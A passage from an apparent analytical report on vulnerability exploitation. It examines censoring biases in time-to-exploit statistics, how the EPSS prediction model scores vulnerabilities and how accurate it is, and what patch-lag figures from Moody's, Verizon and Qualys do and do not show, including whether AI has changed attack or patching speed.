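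Late additions distort the early years more, because CISA's catalogue opened in November 2021. A flaw disclosed in July 2018 could not be listed until three years and four months later, even if attackers exploited it on the day of disclosure. In a series that uses listing dates, the oldest vulnerabilities therefore seem to have been exploited especially slowly.

### Attacks that have not happened yet

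Some vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 will first be attacked in 2027 or 2028, so any count made today misses them. This effect, which statisticians call censoring, removes long intervals from recent years but leaves them in older ones, so the average time-to-exploit for recent years comes out too short.

In a hypothetical batch of vulnerabilities disclosed on the same day, attackers eventually exploit 30: ten within a week, ten at even intervals in months 2 to 12, and ten in years 2 and 3. Three such batches are disclosed on different dates and follow the same pattern of attacks. An analyst counts the exploited vulnerabilities in all three on 1 July 2026.

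| Batch disclosed | Time since disclosure | Attacks so far | Median *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 3 years | 30 | About six and a half months |
| July 2025 | 1 year | 20 | About 25 days |
| January 2026 | 6 months | 15 | Under a week |

A chart of these medians would show time-to-exploit falling sharply over three years, although the attackers behaved identically each time. If measured in 2029, the January 2026 batch would also have a median of six and a half months.

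The same effect appears in the Zero Day Clock's own numbers. Of the exploited vulnerabilities from 2018, 19% had an exploit at or before disclosure, compared with 54% of those from 2025. But slow cases from 2018 had more than seven years to appear, while those from 2025 had at most 18 months. The 2018 median was 771 days, so only half of that year's cases had an exploit by day 771. Counting only those cases would raise the 2018 share to 19 in 50, or 38%, and a shorter cutoff of 18 months would raise it at least as much. Given equal time for exploits to appear, the share rose from at least 38% to 54%, a much smaller increase than from 19%.

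The median of 0 is fragile for the same reason. Exploitation came at or before disclosure in 54% of cases, so adding only 8% more cases, all exploited after disclosure, would bring that share down to half. Such additions are likely, since 30% of the flaws newly listed in VulnCheck's half-year figures had been public for over a year.

Censoring can't explain all of the rise in very fast exploitation in the Clock's data. In 2018, 19% of 273 cases, or 52 vulnerabilities, had an exploit at or before disclosure. In 2025 the share was 54%, which means at least 147 vulnerabilities, because no yearly sample before 2026 was smaller than 2018's. Exploits recorded later can add cases to a year but can't remove these. The number of very fast cases on record therefore grew to almost three times its 2018 level or more, though better detection and broader sources could account for part of that growth.

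Mayoral-Vilches warns that the 2026 figures, based on about 73 cases, will change as more of the year's cases are added. The 2024 and 2025 data are also incomplete, but Mayoral-Vilches does not include this in the list of caveats. The list does include the fact that most of the fall in time-to-exploit came before AI agents were in general use.

### Equal windows and survival curves

The simplest remedy is to track every vulnerability for the same length of time. Mosk measures the share of all disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within one month. For the large US firms in his study, that share was 1.4% before April 2026. The calculation includes vulnerabilities with no known attack, and a flaw from 2018 has no more time to accumulate attacks than one from 2026.

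VulnCheck has a similar count of vulnerabilities with evidence of attack within 31 days of publication. It found roughly 200 among those published in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. On this measure, early exploitation has held steady, though the latest number may still rise because flaws published in June had not been public for 31 days when the half-year ended. The steady count appears to conflict with Google's increase from 11 exploited flaws a month to 18, but the two organisations collect different cases, and VulnCheck's list is several times longer and contains many WordPress plugins.

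A survival curve uses more of the data than a single window does. It shows, for each number of days *t* after disclosure, the share of vulnerabilities that attackers have not yet exploited. The usual way to calculate it, the Kaplan–Meier method, is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …,

with one factor for each time up to *t* at which attacks occurred. Here *d* is the number of vulnerabilities first attacked at that time, and *n* is the number that had been public for that long without an attack. A vulnerability counts in *n* for as long as analysts have been able to watch it and then drops out, so a recent one contributes what it can.

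Suppose each of the invented batches contained 3,000 vulnerabilities, and an analyst has one batch with three years of data and another with six months. In the first week attackers exploit 20 of the 6,000. By the end of six months they have exploited 10 of the remaining 5,980. After that only the older batch is under observation, and attackers exploit 15 of its remaining 2,985. The calculation is

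(1 − 20/6,000) × (1 − 10/5,980) × (1 − 15/2,985) = 0.99.

So the analyst estimates that 99% of vulnerabilities go three years without a known attack. This is correct, since attackers exploit 30 in every 3,000, and the analyst didn't have to wait for the younger batch to age. As far as anyone knows, most vulnerabilities are never attacked, so the curve never comes near 50% and there is no median time-to-exploit for all vulnerabilities.

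By contrast, the survival curves in the Zero Day Clock's data include only vulnerabilities that already have an exploit, so every curve must fall to zero by the day of counting. In the invented batch, such a curve drawn after six months would show a third of the flaws (5 of 15) still unexploited after the first week, while one drawn after three years would show two thirds (20 of 30). These curves appear to correct for censoring but have the same bias as the medians.

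Even a proper survival curve changes when evidence of an old attack arrives late. The method also assumes that newly disclosed vulnerabilities will be attacked at the same rate as older ones were, which is doubtful when attackers' tools are changing quickly. Because the curve starts on the day of disclosure, attacks before that day need separate handling. An analyst can count them as attacks on day zero, but the curve then doesn't show how early they were.

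Growth in the number of CVEs can also make the exploited share misleading. If researchers publish thousands more minor flaws that no attacker wants, the share falls and the curve rises, but a company running the same software as before is no safer. The number of quickly exploited flaws is therefore worth reporting alongside the share.

### The check against the EU database

Mayoral-Vilches repeated the analysis with the European Union Vulnerability Database, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The database had usable dates for 1,632 exploited vulnerabilities. The interval ran from CVE publication to the day the vulnerability entered the list of exploited vulnerabilities, which for Larkfile would be 11 days. The median was 202 days for vulnerabilities published in 2021, 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023, and it stayed in single digits afterwards.

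Of the 1,632 vulnerabilities in the European data, 1,628 (99.8%) are also in CISA's catalogue. Only the other four come from European observers, so the check can't show that they saw the decline independently. Mayoral-Vilches at first calls the European data separate, then withdraws that description in a later appendix. The check does show that the decline does not depend on using the Clock's dates for exploits.

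The size of the decline is also open to question. Mayoral-Vilches describes a fall from about 200 days to single digits among vulnerabilities published after CISA's catalogue opened. But the figure of about 200 days is for 2021, and the catalogue opened in November of that year, so most of those vulnerabilities were published before it opened. The first full year without this problem is 2022, when the median was 24 days. The drop from 24 days to 5 is still clear but far smaller, and slow cases from the later years have had less time to appear.

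### The forecast for 2028

The Zero Day Clock also fits an exponential decay to its medians, a curve that falls by the same proportion every year. When extended, the curve reaches one day in 2028. The fit's *R*² is 0.98, where 1 would mean that the curve passes through every point.

The observed median was already 0 days in 2025, but the Clock's curve does not reach one day until 2028. An exponential curve that falls from 771 days in 2018 to one day in 2028 halves about once a year, which gives 28 days for 2023 and 7 days for 2025. The data show 5.3 and 0 days. The Clock's actual curve may not start at exactly 771 days, but any curve that first reaches one day in 2028 is above the observed value for 2025.

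Part of the problem is that an exponential decay approaches zero without reaching it, so it cannot reproduce a median of zero or below. Mayoral-Vilches writes that time-to-exploit cannot fall below zero and that the curve must therefore flatten. That holds only if exploits from before disclosure count as zero, and they do not in Mandiant's data, where the mean has been negative since 2024.

A high *R*² is little evidence that the extrapolation is reliable, because eight or so yearly values that fall steeply will lie close to many smooth curves, and those curves can give different forecasts. The values also contain the biases already described, with late additions raising the early years and censoring lowering the recent ones, so the curve projects those biases forward along with any real change in attackers' speed. The projected dates are also unstable. For the European data, Mayoral-Vilches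 has the median reaching one day around 2029 in the text but in 2026 in a chart caption.

A testable forecast would fix the time window in advance. For example, it might predict what share of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2028 will have evidence of attack within 30 days of disclosure. Analysts could first calculate that share at the end of January 2029.

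## Predicting which vulnerabilities will be attacked

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published vulnerability (CVE) a probability, updated daily, that somebody will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, publishes the scores for free. Defenders mostly use them to decide what to patch first. The scores might also help measure AI's effect, because a model trained on earlier attacks gives an expected number of attacks to compare with the number that occurred.

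### How EPSS produces a score

EPSS learns from records of attacks and facts about each vulnerability. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes both sets of data for the third version of the model. The attack records came from four organisations with large sensor networks, including GreyNoise, and cover 12,243 vulnerabilities from July 2016 to December 2022. An attempt counts even if it fails or the targeted machine doesn't have the flaw. In the PHP2Shell case, EPSS would therefore forecast events like the request to Amazon's honeypot, not the break-ins at the firewall customers. It could not have forecast that request, because it scores only published CVEs.

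The score was based on 1,477 inputs about each vulnerability. Many, such as the vendor, the type of flaw and phrases like "remote attacker", come from the CVE record and the NVD. Others can change after publication, including exploit code on GitHub or in Metasploit, mentions on Twitter and a listing in CISA's catalogue. Of the classes of input, published exploit code had the strongest average influence on the score.

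A machine learning program then builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. This training happens only occasionally, but the system refreshes the inputs and runs the trained model on them every day, so a score can jump the day after someone posts an exploit.

A new attack on a vulnerability does not directly raise its score. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. Some of the attack data is commercial, and daily scores that reflected it would reveal what the companies sell. A model given this data would also learn to treat every vulnerability without a recorded attack as safe, although sensors miss many attacks. FIRST advises anyone with evidence of exploitation to rely on that evidence instead of the score.

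*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) proposed estimating the chance that a vulnerability would be attacked in the first twelve months after disclosure. Practitioners found a year too long for planning their next round of patches, so the second version of EPSS switched to a 30-day window.

| Version | Released | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early 2021 | 16 inputs, simple enough for a spreadsheet |
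| 2 | Early 2022 | 1,164 inputs, decision trees, 30-day forecast |
| 3 | March 2023 | More sources of attack data, 1,477 inputs |
| 4 | March 2025 | Malware activity and detections on individual computers also count as attacks |
| 5 | June 2026 | Better recognition of exploit code, recalibrated probabilities |

### How accurate the scores are

Suppose a company tracks 1,000 vulnerabilities and flags the 50 with the highest scores. Over the next month, attackers attack 40 of the 1,000, including 30 that the company flagged. Coverage is the share of attacked vulnerabilities that the company had flagged, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Efficiency is the share of flagged vulnerabilities that were attacked, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Flagging more vulnerabilities usually raises coverage and lowers efficiency.

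Calibration is separate from ranking and measures how closely a model's probabilities match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gave 200 flaws a score of 10%, attackers would target about 20 of them. A model that gave all 1,000 flaws in this example a score of 4% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Ranking matters most for deciding which flaws to patch first, while calibration matters most for estimating how many attacks to expect.

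Jacobs and colleagues trained version 3 on data from November 2021 to October 2022. To test it, they scored all vulnerabilities as they stood on 1 December 2022 and compared the scores with attacks in the following 30 days. With a cut-off of 36%, the model flagged 3.5% of published vulnerabilities, with 67.8% coverage and 78.5% efficiency.

The model also had a reported Brier score of 0.0162. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an attack and 0 for none, so lower is better. The score is low partly because attacks are rare. Sensors recorded attacks on almost 8,000 of about 192,000 vulnerabilities that December, so a forecast of 4% for every vulnerability would have scored about 0.04. The model's error was less than half of that, which is a good result. Forecast and observed frequencies also matched closely when plotted against each other,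 which is more direct evidence of calibration.

Empirical Security, which develops EPSS, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that the current version has a ranking score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data from May 2026. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. Version 3's score of 0.779, from its own paper, isn't directly comparable because that test used different attack data and Empirical Security doesn't name the measure behind its figures.

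Outsiders cannot repeat any of these tests in full, because FIRST does not share the attack data, the model or the code. A member of the EPSS group calls the process opaque in a critique published by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and notes that the group does not formally oversee the model's development.

### Severity, probability and timing

The best-known vulnerability score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10, based on what a flaw would let an attacker do and how difficult it is to reach. It does not forecast attacks. Suppose Larkfile's flaw has a severity of 8.6. That rating stays the same whether or not anybody attacks. The flaw's EPSS score might be 2% on 12 March, when the CVE record appears, and 30% on 17 March, the day after the researcher posts exploit code. Neither EPSS score gives the date of an attack. A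 30% chance over 30 days is compatible with an attack the next morning or four weeks later, and the accounting firm lost its files on 14 March, three days before the 30% score.

FIRST's *The EPSS Model* shows how much a vulnerability's severity and its probability of attack differ in practice. In October 2023, sensors recorded attacks on 3,852 of the 139,473 vulnerabilities that had a current CVSS score.

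| Rule | Flaws flagged | Of these, attacked | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or higher | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% | 65% |

The severity rule caught more of the attacked flaws, but only by flagging more than half of all flaws. Scoring systems also rank flaws differently. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) summarises a comparison of four systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, in which only five flaws appeared in every system's top 100. Some of that disagreement is to be expected, because the systems measure different things.

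### Whether the scores fail against fast attackers

Mayoral-Vilches used the EU's vulnerability database to test whether EPSS or CVSS scores predict how soon a vulnerability will be exploited, and concluded that neither does. Among exploited vulnerabilities published after 2021, those with higher EPSS scores took slightly longer to be exploited, which is why Mayoral-Vilches calls the score "inverted". Of the vulnerabilities exploited within a day, 42% had an EPSS score below 10%. CVSS did no better, since the median time to exploitation for 2024–2026 was between 3 and 11 days in every severity band.

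This is a fair warning to anyone who uses EPSS to decide what must be patched by tomorrow, but it does not properly test EPSS's forecast, which is the probability of exploitation within 30 days. FIRST explains in its answers to users that the developers considered modelling the time until exploitation but chose the 30-day probability because they thought it more practical. *The EPSS Model* states that predicting exactly what attackers will exploit and when "just isn't possible". Both documents explain EPSS in general and do not reply to Mayoral-Vilches.

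The data also leave out every flaw that nobody exploited, which EPSS is meant to tell apart from the rest. Suppose 1,000 flaws have a score of 40% and 10,000 have a score of 1%. Attackers exploit 400 of the first group and 100 of the second, exactly as forecast. If the median time to exploitation is 12 days for the 400 and 3 days for the 100, high scores will go with slower exploitation in a dataset of the 500 exploited flaws, even though every probability was right. A pattern like this is plausible because an obscure flaw may enter a catalogue only after someone catches attackers using it.

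The correlation is weak. Mayoral-Vilches reports a rank correlation of 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. With well over a thousand flaws in the database, even a correlation this small can be statistically significant.

Mayoral-Vilches used scores from 1 July 2026, often years after the attacks, and argues that later revisions could only have made EPSS look better. But older flaws have had more time to accumulate exploit code and references, which can raise their scores, and they have longer recorded times to exploitation. That alone could produce a small positive correlation between score and time to exploitation. A better test would use each flaw's score on the day after publication and include flaws nobody attacked. *Ties at the Top* (2026) comes closer to this design by comparing scores on a given day with later additions to CISA's catalogue, excluding flaws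 that were already listed.

The figure of 42% is close to the 37% of all attacked flaws, fast or slow, that the 10% cut-off missed in FIRST's October 2023 example. The samples and definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the cut-off doesn't seem to miss the fastest attacks unusually often. FIRST also calls the 10% cut-off arbitrary, and a flaw with a score of 8% is still well above the average flaw's chance of attack.

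In the data Mayoral-Vilches uses, the median time to exploitation for 2019–2021 was near 550 days in every CVSS severity band. Mayoral-Vilches writes that severity "no longer" ranks flaws by how quickly they are exploited, but it didn't in those years either, so AI agents can't have caused the failure.

Ramy Houssaini of Cloudflare told CSO, a security trade magazine, that AI has made both CVSS and EPSS outdated by cutting time-to-exploit to minutes, while EPSS relies on "lagging, 30-day historical data". The 30 days are the period EPSS forecasts, not the period its data covers, and its inputs change daily. He is right, though, that a score updated daily is little help against an attack that starts within minutes of disclosure.

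### Estimating attacks that have already happened

A high EPSS score says nothing certain about the past, and catalogues of exploited flaws are incomplete. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed using old EPSS scores to fill the gap. Their measure, LEV, estimates the probability that someone has observed an attack on a flaw at any time since its first EPSS score. It is

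LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the EPSS score at the start of one 30-day period. If the last period is shorter, its score shrinks in proportion.

One of Mell and Spring's examples is a flaw in a WordPress plugin. Its score never rose above 16% and was mostly about 5%, but over 20 periods those chances combine to give a LEV of 70%. Mell and Spring suggest using LEV to look for flaws missing from a catalogue and to estimate how many it should contain. They don't intend LEV to replace catalogues. Even a list of every flaw with a LEV of at least 10% would include less than 60% of the entries in CISA's catalogue.

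LEV can be far too high when attackers keep targeting the same flaws, although it is presented as a lower bound on the grounds that a flaw attacked once is more likely to be attacked again. For example, if 100 similar flaws each score 5% every month and attackers target the same five every time, the scores are perfectly calibrated. After 20 months, however, the formula gives each flaw a LEV of 64%, which implies 64 exploited flaws instead of five.

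Attackers return to the same flaws. The almost 8,000 vulnerabilities with recorded attacks in December 2022 amount to about two thirds of all those with any recorded attack in the previous six and a half years. LEV, when applied to every CVE in January 2025, implies that attackers had exploited 14.6% of them, more than twice the 6.4% that Jacobs and colleagues had counted by the end of 2022. Two more years of attacks, gaps in the sensors' coverage and the poorer quality of early EPSS scores could explain part of the difference. Mell and Spring say that LEV's assumption of independence may be wrong and that its margin of error is unknown.

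LEV can't supply the first-attack dates missing from time-to-exploit data either. A LEV of 70% means only that an attack has probably happened by now.

### What the forecasts can say about AI

Adding up the EPSS scores of a set of vulnerabilities gives the number expected to be attacked. For 1,000 vulnerabilities with a score of 2% each, that number is 20. If the attacks are independent, the actual count would typically differ from 20 by four or five through chance alone. A count of 35 would therefore suggest that something had changed since the model was trained, such as attackers' tools or the number of sensors detecting attacks.

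Mosk used EPSS as a baseline of this kind when studying Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected firms early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. As these firms disclosed more vulnerabilities, the number of attacks expected from EPSS scores rose, but observed exploitation did not. This is evidence against the fear that more disclosures automatically mean more attacks, but it does not directly measure how fast attackers act. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because EPSS forecasts attempts that sensors can see, while Mosk takes observed exploitation from catalogues, which list far fewer flaws and often list them late. The change over time is therefore more informative than the size of the gap, which later evidence could still narrow.

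Retraining the model also changes the baseline. A model retrained on attacks that involved AI will predict more such attacks, so the surplus that AI caused disappears from the comparison. Version 5 was released in the middle of Mosk's study period, and according to a press release from Empirical Security (2026), its training was partly done "with the Mythos crisis in mind". Mosk found that the new version changed the average score little. Individual scores could still change a lot. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June 2026, the planned release date. For 10,000 flaws with the same scores, the expected number of attacks would have risen from 4 to 71. An analyst who compares individual flaws or small groups across that date could mistake the effect of the new version for a change in the threat.

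AI-written exploit code can affect both the forecast and the number of attacks, so comparing the two can misstate AI's effect. Suppose researchers use AI to publish working exploits for 100 flaws that would otherwise have had none. The average score rises from 2% to 10%, and the number of flaws attacked rises from 2 to 10. The forecast is correct, so the comparison shows no surplus, even though AI led to eight more attacks. If the published code doesn't work but the model scores it as if it did, the average score still rises to 10% while attackers target only two flaws, so AI appears to have prevented eight attacks. Exploits that attackers keep to themselves have the opposite effect, because they add attacks without raising the score.

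A better baseline would be a model trained only on attacks from before capable AI agents existed, using only facts known at disclosure and no exploit code. EPSS version 1 used facts available at disclosure, but its 16 inputs included published exploit code, and it was much less accurate than later versions. Freezing a model for a couple of years seems workable. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, version 3 lost only a little accuracy in the two years after its release. Outside researchers can download old scores, but they can't use version 3 to score a flaw disclosed today because they don't have the model. The developers could score new flaws with version 3 and publish the results beside the current scores.

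Flaws with low EPSS scores would be worth examining separately. *FORGE* (2026) tested AI agents on known vulnerabilities in a laboratory and found that they succeeded about equally often whether the EPSS score was high or low, at about $1.50 per vulnerability. Success in a laboratory doesn't show what attackers will choose to do, and they may still ignore most flaws because they offer little to steal. But if attackers have ignored some flaws only because writing an exploit took too much work, cheap agents could lead them to attack those flaws. Attacks would then exceed the frozen model's predictions mainly among flaws with low scores. New sensors could produce the same pattern if they cover products that the old ones missed, so an analyst would have to count only attacks detected by a fixed set of sensors.

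## Patch lag: how long systems stay open to attack

EPSS estimates whether attackers will try a vulnerability, but their attempts can succeed only on systems that still have it. The number of such systems depends on how long the vendor takes to release a patch and how long each user then takes to install it. The second delay is called patch lag. In the Larkfile example, the hospital took 41 days to install the patch, and the warehouse never installed it.

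### How long vendors take to produce a patch

Vendors develop most patches before disclosure, according to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), which models attack and defence mathematically. But a study by Li and colleagues, cited in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, found that 26.4% of 3,094 vulnerabilities still had no patch 30 days after disclosure. Among exploited vulnerabilities whose first recorded patch came after disclosure, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median gap of 13.3 days, though Red Hat's late patch dates may inflate it. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), which looked only at source code, found that developers took a median of 34 days to create a patch.

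Some patches have to pass through more than one vendor. *Aftershock* (2026) followed fixes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to Android phones, which run a modified version of it. It examined 201 pairings of a vulnerability with a maintained version of Android's kernel, and in 39% of them the fix took more than 30 days to arrive. Fixes took longer to reach Google's Pixel phones. In the eight cases where a fix reached a Pixel model, it took more than 60 days, and in four of those it took more than 180. Nine other cases had no fix by the end of the study. The sample is small, but it shows that someone who installs every update on the day it arrives can still be months behind the original patch.

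### How long users take to install it

The newest published figure is a median of 87 days to patch known exploited vulnerabilities. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reported it on 19 October, citing research by the credit-rating company Moody's. The data are from February, and Moody's had already published the same figure in April in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026).

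Moody's studied about 9,500 organisations with credit ratings, using scans by Bitsight, a company that looks for flaws visible from the internet. It measured the time from when a scan first detected a flaw on an organisation's systems to when scans no longer found it. At a typical organisation, half of the flaws from CISA's catalogue disappear within 87 days, compared with 107 days for other flaws and 59 for those linked to ransomware. Bitsight often needs days or weeks to start detecting a new flaw, so the time since disclosure is longer than 87 days, although Poireault counts the 87 days from disclosure.

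A flaw can also disappear from the data because somebody switched the machine off. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting AI models. Of the addresses with an outdated version at the start, between 0.4% and 2.9% had upgraded by the end, depending on the flaw, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Companies with credit ratings probably patch more often than the owners of these servers, but some of the disappearances in Moody's data will also come from machines that nobody patched.

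Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws in CISA's catalogue, up from 32 the year before. They fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. Since most were never fully fixed, 43 days can't be the median for all of them and presumably covers only the ones that were. The full report, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025.

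Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) tracks the share of flaws left unpatched over time instead of giving a single average. Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning and automated patching, was a research partner on Verizon's report. It analysed more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations, each for one flaw from CISA's catalogue on one machine. In the year to October 2025, 35% of these flaws were still open four weeks after CISA listed them, compared with 27% the year before. After a year, 9% were still open.

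Qualys also reports that owners closed 91% of its records, which seems to conflict with Verizon's 26%. The figures probably differ because they count different units. A company that patches 95 of its 100 machines has closed 95% of its records but hasn't fully fixed the flaw.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | First detection from outside | Flaw no longer visible | Half gone in 87 days |
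| Verizon | Not given in the summary | Organisation has fully resolved the flaw | Median of 43 days |
| Qualys, closed records only | First detection on the machine | Flaw closed on that machine | Median of 9 days, mean of 23.6 |
| Qualys, all records | Listing by CISA | Flaw closed on that machine | 35% open after 28 days, 9% after a year |

None of these clocks is known to start with the patch's release, so they measure patch lag only approximately.

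### Medians, means and half-lives

A half-life is the time in which owners patch half of the systems that are still unpatched. With a constant half-life of 87 days, half of the systems are still unpatched after 87 days, a quarter after 174 and an eighth after 261. The median patch lag is then also 87 days, and the mean is 87 ÷ ln 2, or about 126 days.

If systems are patched at a constant rate, the mean time to patch is 1.44 times the median. In practice, the gap is often far larger. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java framework, Qualys found a median of 49 days and a mean of 266, which is 5.4 times as long, and an organisation could truthfully report either number.

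Qualys's 9 days, Verizon's 43 and Moody's 87 cover three different populations and were counted in three different ways, so a line joining them on a chart would not be evidence that patching has become almost ten times slower. When citing Verizon's figure, the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* mislabels the 43-day median as a "mean".

Comparisons with attackers' speed have the same problem. Moody's compares its 87 days with an estimate by the security firm Flashpoint that attackers took an average of 44 days from disclosure to first exploitation in 2025. Flashpoint's figure is a mean over vulnerabilities and measures the time to the first attack anywhere, while Moody's is a median and measures the time until half of the flaws are fixed. Comparing them doesn't show how many systems attackers reached before a patch was installed. Qualys similarly reports that defenders were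 slower than attackers for 88% of 52 well-documented flaws, comparing the average time to close a flaw with the time to its first attack. For half of the 52, attacks began before disclosure, so defenders would have counted as slower however quickly they patched.

Leaving out unfinished cases can reverse a trend. Qualys's mean time from detection to closure, which covers only closed records, fell from 32.0 days to 23.6, while the share of records still open rose from 3.6% to 8.9%. The company concludes that organisations patched faster, but the open records are mostly slow cases, so the mean could have fallen without anyone patching faster. The same censoring makes recent time-to-exploit figures look short.

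### What an earlier attack adds to exposure

Moody's 87 days can serve for a rough calculation of how much an earlier attack matters. The calculation assumes that owners patch at a constant rate, which is also how *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* models installation, with a half-life of about 100 days. If *h* is the half-life, the share of systems still unpatched *t* days after the patch comes out is

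*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

With *h* = 87, all systems are unpatched on day 0, 96% on day 5 and 79% on day 30. If attacks begin on day *a* and continue indefinitely, the average exposure after that day is the area under the curve from *a* onwards:

*E*(*a*) = (*h* ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−*a*/*h*).

The average covers all systems, including those patched before day *a*, which count as zero.

| Attacks begin | Half-life of 87 days | Half-life of 43.5 days |
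|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 96% unpatched, 121 days of exposure | 92% unpatched, 58 days |
| Day 0 | 100% unpatched, 126 days of exposure | 100% unpatched, 63 days |

Bringing the first attack forward from day 5 to day 0 adds only about five days of exposure, because no system can be exposed for more than five extra days. Halving patch lag removes about 63 days. By this measure, an organisation with a patching half-life of three months gains much more from patching faster than it loses when attackers start a few days sooner.

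This result depends on every unpatched day being equally dangerous, a reasonable approximation when attackers keep trying for months. But in the PHP2Shell case, attackers made millions of attempts on the day of disclosure. If an attack reaches every vulnerable system on its first day, only the share unpatched on that day matters. Halving patch lag then lowers that share from 96% to 92% for an attack on day 5 and doesn't change it for an attack on day 0.

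When attacks start long before disclosure, much of the exposure can come before anyone is able to patch. In an example from Qualys, attackers used Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool, for 30 days before disclosure. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines, so it accumulated 12,000 machine-days of exposure in that time, or 36% of the total of roughly 33,000. Another 19% came in the first 23 days after disclosure and 44% after that.

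### How real patching curves change the result

Qualys's data show that patching slows down over time. The half-lives in this table follow from its percentages for the year to October 2025.

| Days since CISA's listing | Still open | Half-life until the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 21 days |
| 7 | 68% | 22 days |
| 28 | 35% | 82 days |
| 91 | 21% | 147 days |
| 182 | 13% | 317 days |
| 364 | 9% | |

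The curve starts at 86% because some owners patched on or before the day CISA listed the flaw. If owners had kept patching at the pace of the first four weeks, fewer than 5% of the flaws would have been open at day 91 and almost none after a year.

A mixture of fast and slow systems can produce this shape even if patching doesn't slow down on any of them. Suppose half of a company's machines are laptops with a half-life of 10 days, and half are servers with a half-life of 200 days. The company has patched half of its machines after about 32 days. If the unpatched share kept halving every 32 days, it would be an eighth after 96 days, but in this example it is 36%, nearly all of it servers. Qualys found differences of this size. Laptops and other end-user machines had median closing times consistently below 14 days, while one flaw in Cisco's network equipment had a median of 232 days.

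Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an average exposure in the first year of about 70 days if attacks begin on the day of the listing and 66 if they begin five days later, so the earlier start still adds only about four days. Average exposure would fall by 36 days if owners patched everything still open at day 91, but by only about three if they did all the patching of the first four weeks in half the time.

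Patching is very slow late in the first year. From day 280 to day 364, the open share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%, a half-life of more than two years. If that pace continued, the years after the first would add about 100 days to average exposure, more than the first year itself contributes. This extrapolation is crude, especially since Qualys observed flaws listed late in the period for less than a year, but the median of 9 days does not reflect this slow patching at all.

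Moody's found that industries in which more organisations had a known exploited flaw open for at least 45 days also had more security incidents over the following two years. Average patching speed had no clear relationship with incidents. Organisations with many internet-facing systems tend to have both more old flaws and more incidents, which weakens the evidence that old flaws lead to break-ins. The finding is still a reason to report how many systems remain open after 90 days or a year alongside any average.

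### Systems that will never get a patch

For some systems, patch lag never ends because the manufacturer has stopped making updates. The American agencies CISA and FBI and the British NCSC call a device unsupported when its maker no longer monitors it for defects or issues security updates. Their fact sheet covers edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, which connect an organisation's network to the internet.

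Unsupported software is common. Markatos, Smaragdakis and their co-authors examined 44.3 million internet-facing machines and found that more than 6 million ran at least one popular program in a version past its end of life. Running an old version doesn't prove that attackers can break in, but they do target unsupported equipment. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) examined 181 edge-device vulnerabilities exploited in 2025, and 42.5% of them affected devices that were, or probably were, past end of life. More than three quarters of the 181 were missing from CISA's catalogue, so patching figures based on that catalogue, including Moody's 87 days, leave them out.

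Owners of routers and similar hardware often don't know that support has ended. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* reports that these devices often stay in service for six to ten years, with nothing on them to warn the owner.

Even a small share of unsupported systems limits how much faster patching can reduce exposure. With an 87-day half-life and attacks from day 0, average exposure in the first year is 119 days, and halving patch lag cuts it to 63. If 10% of systems can never get a patch, halving patch lag cuts average exposure from 143 days to 93. The unsupported systems account for 36.5 of those days in both cases, and they will add the same amount every year until somebody replaces or disconnects them.

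### Whether AI has sped up testing and installation

An AI agent could read an advisory, match it to a list of machines and test the update before anyone installs it. The patching figures can't yet show how much of this happens in practice. Verizon's and Qualys's data end in October 2025 and Moody's in February 2026, before Anthropic gave selected firms access to Mythos Preview. Moody's cautioned in October that patching times may have changed since its data were collected, according to Poireault. SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity* cites Moody's finding that patching had not become significantly more effective, but this doesn't cover the newest models either.

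Qualys attributes the short closing times for end-user machines to automated patching, an older form of automation that most servers and network equipment lack. This difference counts against Verizon's suggestion, relayed by Abbasi (2026) in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, that Qualys's data may reveal a "speed of light" for patching by people. The share of flaws still open a week after detection did stay between 58% and 64% for four years, but an overall share that stable can hide large differences between kinds of equipment, and the limit evidently differs between laptops and firewalls. An AI agent has less time left to save where an organisation already lets software install updates unattended.

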